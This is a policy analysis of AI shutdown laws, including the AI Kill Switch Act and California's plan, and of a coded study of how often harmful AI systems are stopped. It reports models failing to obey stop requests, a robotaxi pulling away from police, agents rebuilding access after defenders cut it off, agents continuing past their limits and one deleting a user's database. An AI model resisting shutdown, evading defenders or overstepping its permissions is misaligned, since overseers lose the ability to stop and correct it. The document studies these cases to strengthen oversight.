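In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Klaassen and Frazier argue that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use these switches, what they would turn off and when this would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act is fairly clear about who decides, and its main problem is how it defines an incident.

On a broad reading, an agent interferes with an instruction to shut down if it postpones a stop request because it has nearly finished its task. Biyani and colleagues found that models failed to stop in 1.4% of tests based on real programming sessions. At that rate, a developer whose agents received 10,000 stop requests a day would have 140 covered incidents daily. The Secretary would then nearly always have grounds for an order, and only the proportionality requirement would limit the use of that power.

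The bill uses the same definition for what companies must report and for when the Secretary may act, but it would work better with two. A broad definition suits reports, because an unnecessary report wastes about an hour of someone's time. An order that could take a model away from millions of people should require serious harm, or strong evidence that serious harm is close. California's proposed test is nearer to this standard, though officials and companies will disagree about what counts as "compelling" evidence.

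Nobody can list every way an AI system might become dangerous, so some uncertainty is unavoidable. A short, narrow order can reasonably rest on weaker evidence than a long, broad one. For example, the law might let an official suspend one account for 48 hours on reasonable suspicion, but require a judge's approval to keep a whole model offline for a month.

### Orders for the wrong reasons

An official could also use the power to punish a company or help its competitors. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the measure is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve an emergency. One clause of the bill gives this worry some support, because it requires a company to be able to suspend accounts that the Secretary identifies as likely to break the law or the company's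 own terms of service. After an unrelated incident, an official could try to add a political opponent's account to an order.

Reason also describes concern that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to the Hugging Face attack. This criticism seems unfair because the sponsors' draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

A statute could still be safer than what exists now. The facts behind the June order were unclear, as Rozenshtein noted, and the public had no good way to find out more. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary would have to tell Congress the determination behind an order, and a court could review it. But the bill sets no deadline for the report or the court's decision.

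Its review process also favours the government too much. If the department ignores a company's request for reconsideration, the order stands, so the department gains by doing nothing. Congress could instead let the order lapse unless the department answers with reasons within five days. It could also limit orders to 14 days unless a judge extends them. California's plan requires officials to withdraw an order when the danger has passed, but an official who issued an order for a bad reason is unlikely to admit that the danger is over.

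Time limits also carry a risk, because an order might expire and let a dangerous model come back online while lawyers are still arguing. That is a good reason to let a judge extend an order quickly, but it doesn't justify leaving one in force indefinitely.

### Services that stop with the model

Paul asked the Senate, "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" The AI Kill Switch Act would not require this, because a hospital's prescription checker falls well below the Act's thresholds. But if the checker runs on a covered company's model, it would stop working whenever that model was shut down. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same concern about businesses in general.

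The best reply is to make orders narrower. If a model is dangerous only when it can run commands on a computer, the developer can disable that ability and leave the prescription checker working. If one customer's agents are causing the trouble, suspending that customer may be enough. The developer can sometimes switch users to an earlier version of the model, though that version may have the same weakness, as Anthropic's older models did in June.

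The bill only partly achieves this. The department must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, and the company must warn users where practicable. But a warning that arrives with the shutdown leaves a hospital no time to prepare. Only the company that receives the order can appeal under the bill's procedure. The hospital might have the best evidence that the shutdown is doing more harm than the model, so it should be able to appeal too.

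### Protecting and testing the switch

Attackers could exploit a shutdown system to take a rival's or a whole country's AI services offline. Having each company carry out the orders it receives reduces this danger, because there is no central control system for attackers to take over. A criminal could still forge an order or bribe somebody inside the company. The company should therefore check the order's digital signature, confirm the order by calling the issuing agency on a number it already has, and require two employees to carry it out. These checks might take ten minutes, which is acceptable for a shutdown affecting millions of people but too slow for suspending one suspicious account, which a single employee should be able to do.

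Thierer also warns that companies may do only what the law requires, creating "a sort of false baseline of safety". This can happen with any standard, but Perez found that leading developers' safety policies did not provide for halting a running model, so a legal minimum would raise the current baseline.

Independent testing is the best part of California's plan, because a company that only has to have a shutdown switch may neglect it. For instance, a tester could start a harmless agent with a sub-agent and a scheduled job, then give the company a shutdown order without warning. The tester would record how long the company took and what was still running an hour later. Repeating the test after each major change would show whether the switch still worked.

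Testers also need some independence. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies they assess. The state's report suggests officials could assign auditors to companies, instead of companies hiring them. California will not have this system ready soon, because the executive order gives its agency until May 2027 just to publish criteria for approving testers.

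### Models beyond an order's reach

An American shutdown order cannot reach a downloaded model running abroad, and the California report acknowledges that copies on outside servers are hard to disable. Even within the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act would not cover most open-weight models, because a developer that gives its model away may not earn $500 million from it.

Lawler uses foreign competition to argue against slowing AI development in general. If the United States slows down and others don't, he says, "We get someone else's AI." This argument is less persuasive against an emergency switch, which puts little burden on a developer until someone uses it. A more specific worry is that customers who fear a sudden shutdown will move to open-weight models, which no authority can turn off. Using the power badly could therefore reduce the number of agents that anyone can stop. Narrow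 orders, time limits and a right of appeal for customers would give them less reason to leave.

A power that covers only the largest hosted models is still worth having if those models can do the most damage. It will become less useful as open-weight models catch up. California's plan to involve cloud providers would extend the power's reach a little, since many people who download a model run it on rented servers.

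### Perez's design

Perez's reforms cover both the shutdown switch and the institutions around it. They would set stated conditions for resuming, require a minimum level of essential services without AI, impose delays before certain harmful actions, and give authorities a deadline to respond to a deployer's credible evidence of danger.

Requiring a shutdown order to state the conditions for resuming would make political misuse harder. Under Perez's rule, the June order would have had to specify a repair, such as a filter that blocked the reported technique in 99% of tests, and anyone could have judged whether the demand was reasonable. A dishonest official could still set impossible conditions, so a judge should be able to review them.

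The conditions for resuming don't specify how much evidence an authority should need to issue the first order. Perez's deadline for a reasoned decision helps more when an authority has good evidence but does nothing. The deadline would let the hospital or wholesaler that first saw the harm force the authority to respond. But if thousands of deployers sent weak complaints, the authority would need enough staff to reject them on time.

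The minimum-service duty is the best answer to the concern that a shutdown would harm services that depend on agents. It makes shutdowns less harmful, including mistaken ones, so officials can act on somewhat weaker evidence. It also costs money every day, even if no emergency comes. Hospitals would have to train staff to do work that an agent normally does, and governments would probably have to pay some of the cost.

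Delays can work on agents that a shutdown order cannot reach. A bank can hold a suspicious transfer for an hour whether the request came from Claude, a downloaded Chinese model or a human thief. Nobody has to identify the model or find its servers, and there is no single shutdown control for an attacker to take over. But a delay works only where the agent needs a service to carry out the action. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used stolen credentials to run their own commands, so holding bank transfers or outgoing emails would not have stopped them.

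## How often harmful AI systems are stopped in practice

People who argue for new shutdown powers assume that harmful AI systems often keep running when someone should have stopped them. Perez tested this on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms involving AI that a nonprofit has compiled since 2020, mostly from press reports. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents Perez analysed (80%).

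### How Perez coded the incidents

The database held 1,480 incidents in May 2026, with a median date in 2024. Perez used 80 of them to develop the coding rules and kept the other 1,400 for the study. Two language models from rival companies, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, did the first round of coding. They read the same press reports on each incident and answered three questions, without access to each other's answers:

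1. Was the AI system central to the harm, or only incidental?
2. What stopped the system, if anything did?
3. Could anyone have stopped it? If not, was the missing element technology or legal authority?

Perez fixed these questions before the coding began, and removed 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental.

When the models disagreed, Perez personally settled the cases involving agents or physical harm. Six fixed rules settled many of the others. The remaining disagreements were resolved against Perez's argument, so an incident counted as a stop if only one of the two models found one.

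Perez registered this procedure publicly before applying it to the whole set, but after both models had finished coding and Perez had reviewed the models' disagreements on 200 incidents. The rules for settling disagreements were therefore less strictly fixed in advance than the questions were.

### What stopped the systems

In the 241 incidents where something did stop the system, it was usually an institution:

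- **A company's own decision (76 incidents).** Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016, after it began producing racist posts.
- **An order from a government agency (58).** California suspended Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars in 2021.
- **A court order (41).** A Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022.
- **A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider (34).**
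- **A technical control built into the system (32).** This is the closest to the popular idea of a kill switch.

Of the 972 incidents in which the system was not stopped, Perez found 340 in which someone could have stopped it but did not. In the other 632, no way to stop it was available, which Perez attributed to missing legal authority in 506 cases and missing technology in 126. Perez found no incident in which a stop would have been impossible in principle.

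American courts kept using COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, for years after critics documented its inaccuracy and racial skew. Switching it off would have been easy, but the law gave no institution the job of reviewing or suspending it. The obstacle was technical in a 2016 crash, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white trailer that its cameras could not distinguish from the bright sky, and the driver died. Stopping the car in time would have required hazard detection that did not yet exist.

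### The different pattern for agents

Perez's category of agentic systems covers self-driving cars and patrolling robots as well as software agents. "Assistive" systems help a person make a decision. The table combines Perez's figures, and the numbers of unused stops are calculated from them.

| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
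|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic | 883 | 155 (17.6%) | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assistive | 210 | 48 (22.9%) | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 (31.7%) | 47 | 5 | 30 |
| All | 1,213 | 241 (19.9%) | 340 | 506 | 126 |

Legal authority was missing in 80% of the gaps across all systems, but technology was missing in 30 of the 35 gaps involving agentic systems. Legal authority was missing in 92% of the gaps involving economic harm but only 20% of those involving physical harm.

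The 80% figure is the wrong one to cite as evidence about AI agents. Agentic systems account for only 35 of the 632 gaps it is based on, and the figures for agentic systems alone suggest the opposite.

The agentic figure is also weak evidence about the software agents that companies now use, because only six of the 30 technical gaps involved software agents. Another 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots, and one involved another kind of system. A car or robot may be unable to recognise a hazard in time, as when a security robot ran into a small child at a Silicon Valley shopping mall in 2016. But a company can already stop a purchasing agent by revoking its credential.

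The table also shows that in 47 of the 82 agentic incidents without a stop, someone could have stopped the system but did not. Missing technology was therefore not the most common problem, even for agentic systems.

Agentic systems were stopped more often than non-agentic ones, with about three times the odds when the type of harm was held constant. Perez cannot tell whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous machines or because the machines are more dangerous. Another possible reason is that regulators can already suspend permits for driverless cars. The result is tentative because the models agreed less often on how autonomous a system was than on what stopped it.

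Perez found only two incidents in which a system resisted being stopped. In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In 2025, the Grok chatbot kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. The data end in May 2026, so they exclude the later attack on Hugging Face, in which agents rebuilt their access when defenders cut it off.

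### Stops that nobody reports

According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), an incident reaches a public database only if someone detects the harm, recognises AI as the cause, records it and reports it, and the report is then picked up and judged to be within the database's scope. Dramatic harms to vocal, English-speaking victims are the most likely to be included. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that the AI Incident Database relies almost entirely on English-language media, and that such data usually reflect how people report incidents more than how often incidents happen.

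A successful stop is easy to miss, because it may leave nothing to report. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 public records of incidents and security flaws involving agents, and they note that "controls that hold are seldom reported". In 390 of the records, the sources did not reveal how any safeguard had performed. (The researchers' employer sells security products for agents.)

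This bias could be large. Suppose AI systems start to cause harm in 1,000 cases, and someone stops them early in half of those cases. If 10% of the stopped cases and 40% of the others reach the database, it will contain 50 stopped cases and 200 unstopped ones. The recorded stop rate would be 20%, the same as Perez's, although the true rate was 50%.

Perez notes that the database also accepts near harms, so it includes some successful stops. But it does not label them consistently, so their number is unknown. The 80% figure describes reported incidents and does not measure how often harmful AI systems in general go unstopped.

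### Withdrawals after the harm

Perez does not count a system as stopped if it was withdrawn only after the harm was done. One mall took its security robots off patrol within days of a collision, but Perez still counts the incident as unstopped.

This rule makes sense for measuring whether anyone prevented the reported harm. But it leaves out withdrawals that prevented later harm, and Perez does not seem to have applied it consistently. Uber suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, and Perez counts that incident as stopped, though the suspension seems no different from the mall's decision. A looser rule would raise the stop rate, but Perez does not estimate by how much. The 972 incidents should therefore not be read as 972 systems that kept running indefinitely.

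### Deepfakes as legal gaps

The finding that most gaps were legal depends heavily on one coding convention. Perez told the models to classify harms from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps, reasoning that victims mainly lack a right to have the content removed and a way to enforce that right across borders. But Perez also acknowledged in the instructions that platforms cannot reliably screen out such content in advance, which sounds like a technical gap.

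Perez tested the convention on 78 cases where a rule based on it had settled a disagreement between the models. Recoding all 78 cases as technical would cut the legal share from 80% to 68%.

That test is too mild, because the models also applied the convention when they agreed. Both models cited it in their reasons for 249 of the 506 legal gaps, according to a rough text search by Perez. Counting those 249 as technical would lower the legal share to 41%, while leaving them out would put it at 67%. Counting them all as technical probably goes too far, since a duty to remove a deepfake would often limit the harm. Still, the legal share could reasonably be anywhere from under half to about 80%, depending on how one classifies deepfakes.

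### How reliable the coding was

Before Perez settled their disagreements, the models gave the same answer on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, and on whether a stop was feasible in 60%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Because most incidents had no stop, the models would have agreed on what stopped the system about 63% of the time by chance. They agreed 80% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.46, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Kappa for feasibility was 0.32. Perez notes that kappa can understate agreement when one answer is much more common than the others. But kappa for the question about stops had reached 0.77 in the last trial of the coding rules, so the full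 set of incidents was evidently harder to code.

Most of the trouble with coding feasibility came from distinguishing available stops that went unused from legal gaps. If a company could have shut down its own system but had no legal duty to do so, one coder might call that an unused stop and another might call it a legal gap. The models' labels differed in this way on 273 of the 972 incidents without a stop.

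Two models can also make the same mistake. Perez re-examined 24 incidents on which the models had agreed and changed the coding in five (21%). Perez chose harder and more serious cases for this audit, so the error rate in the full set is probably lower.

### Which findings survive

The finding that most reported incidents involved no stop is robust to coding errors. If the models had missed a stop in 21% of the 972 incidents coded as having none, about 63% of all 1,213 incidents would still have had no stop. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, without input from Perez, 82.6% had no stop.

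The finding that institutions stop more systems than built-in controls do is also robust, because the margin is 209 incidents to 32. Built-in controls may not be the rarest kind of stop, however, because cut-offs by platforms and cloud providers accounted for only two more incidents.

The share of gaps that are legal is much less certain. Perez reports that it stays at 83% among the cases on which both models agreed, but this does little to resolve the deepfake problem because both models followed the same convention.

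Perez's claim is safer if it combines the legal gaps with the unused stops, since the two were hard to tell apart in the models' classifications. In 846 of the 972 incidents without a stop (87%), the technology to stop the system existed but nobody used it. The share would still be 61% if the 249 deepfake cases were reclassified as technical. For agentic systems, the share is 52 of 82 (63%).

The contrast between agentic and other systems is too large to be due to chance, but Perez did not plan the comparison in advance. The comparison provides good evidence about cars and robots but very little about software agents.

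### Newer records of software agents

A single database misses many incidents involving agents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the AI Incident Database with another public repository. It found 16 incidents with "agent" in the title in the first and 20 in the second, but only six appeared in both. It also found that reports rarely explain which actions needed a person's approval or how much the agent was allowed to do, which makes it harder to tell whether anyone could have stopped the agent.

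*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) examined whether agents that exceed their limits stop on their own. In 13 of 22 incidents from 2025 and 2026, the agent continued instead of stopping or asking for help. In five more, the reports did not mention stopping.

Some agents stopped or tried to stop on their own. Google's Gemini broke off three intrusions after identifying the target as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but a configuration error kept the abort command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times.

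Only one of the 22 incidents happened in ordinary deployment, when Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database. The rest came from tests and training, where developers often give agents difficult or impossible tasks, so the proportion that continued may not apply to everyday work.

### What developers disclose about stop controls

Unlike incident records, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers what developers disclose about their agents before anything goes wrong. Staufer and colleagues collected public information on 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025 and asked the developers for corrections.

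| What they found | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No documented stop option, although the agent runs autonomously | 4 |
| No documented guardrails against harmful actions | 9 |
| No published results from the developer's own safety tests | 25 |
| No information about testing by outsiders | 23 |

The four agents without a documented stop option were Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. Five of the 30 gave users no easy way to intervene before a task finished. Some business platforms only let a customer stop all its agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. On such a platform, a wholesaler could not stop its purchasing agent without also stopping the agent that answers its customers.

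Safety disclosure was generally poor. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. Business agents had the most gaps, with 66% of their entries missing, compared with 44% for chat-based agents. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight categories.

Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, so these figures measure only what developers documented. A developer may have a good stop control that it never described, and the companies commented substantively on only four of the 30 entries. And a documented control may not stop everything, as Khan's tests of agent frameworks showed.

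The Index also leaves out specialised agents and those that developers use only internally, like the ones that attacked Hugging Face. It has not had a newer edition, and its *Further Details* page still describes the December 2025 snapshot. Some of the products have probably changed since then.

### Whether companies know how to stop their systems

In a more recent poll, ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, surveyed more than 3,400 professionals in those and related fields. ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape* (2026) reports that 56% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. Another 32% believed it could do so within 60 minutes, in which time the wholesaler's purchasing agent would spend £90,000 on mistaken orders.

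Some respondents who did not know may have colleagues who do. But only 12% told ISACA that their organisation had a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding its AI systems. Many of those who expected to do so within an hour have therefore probably never tried.
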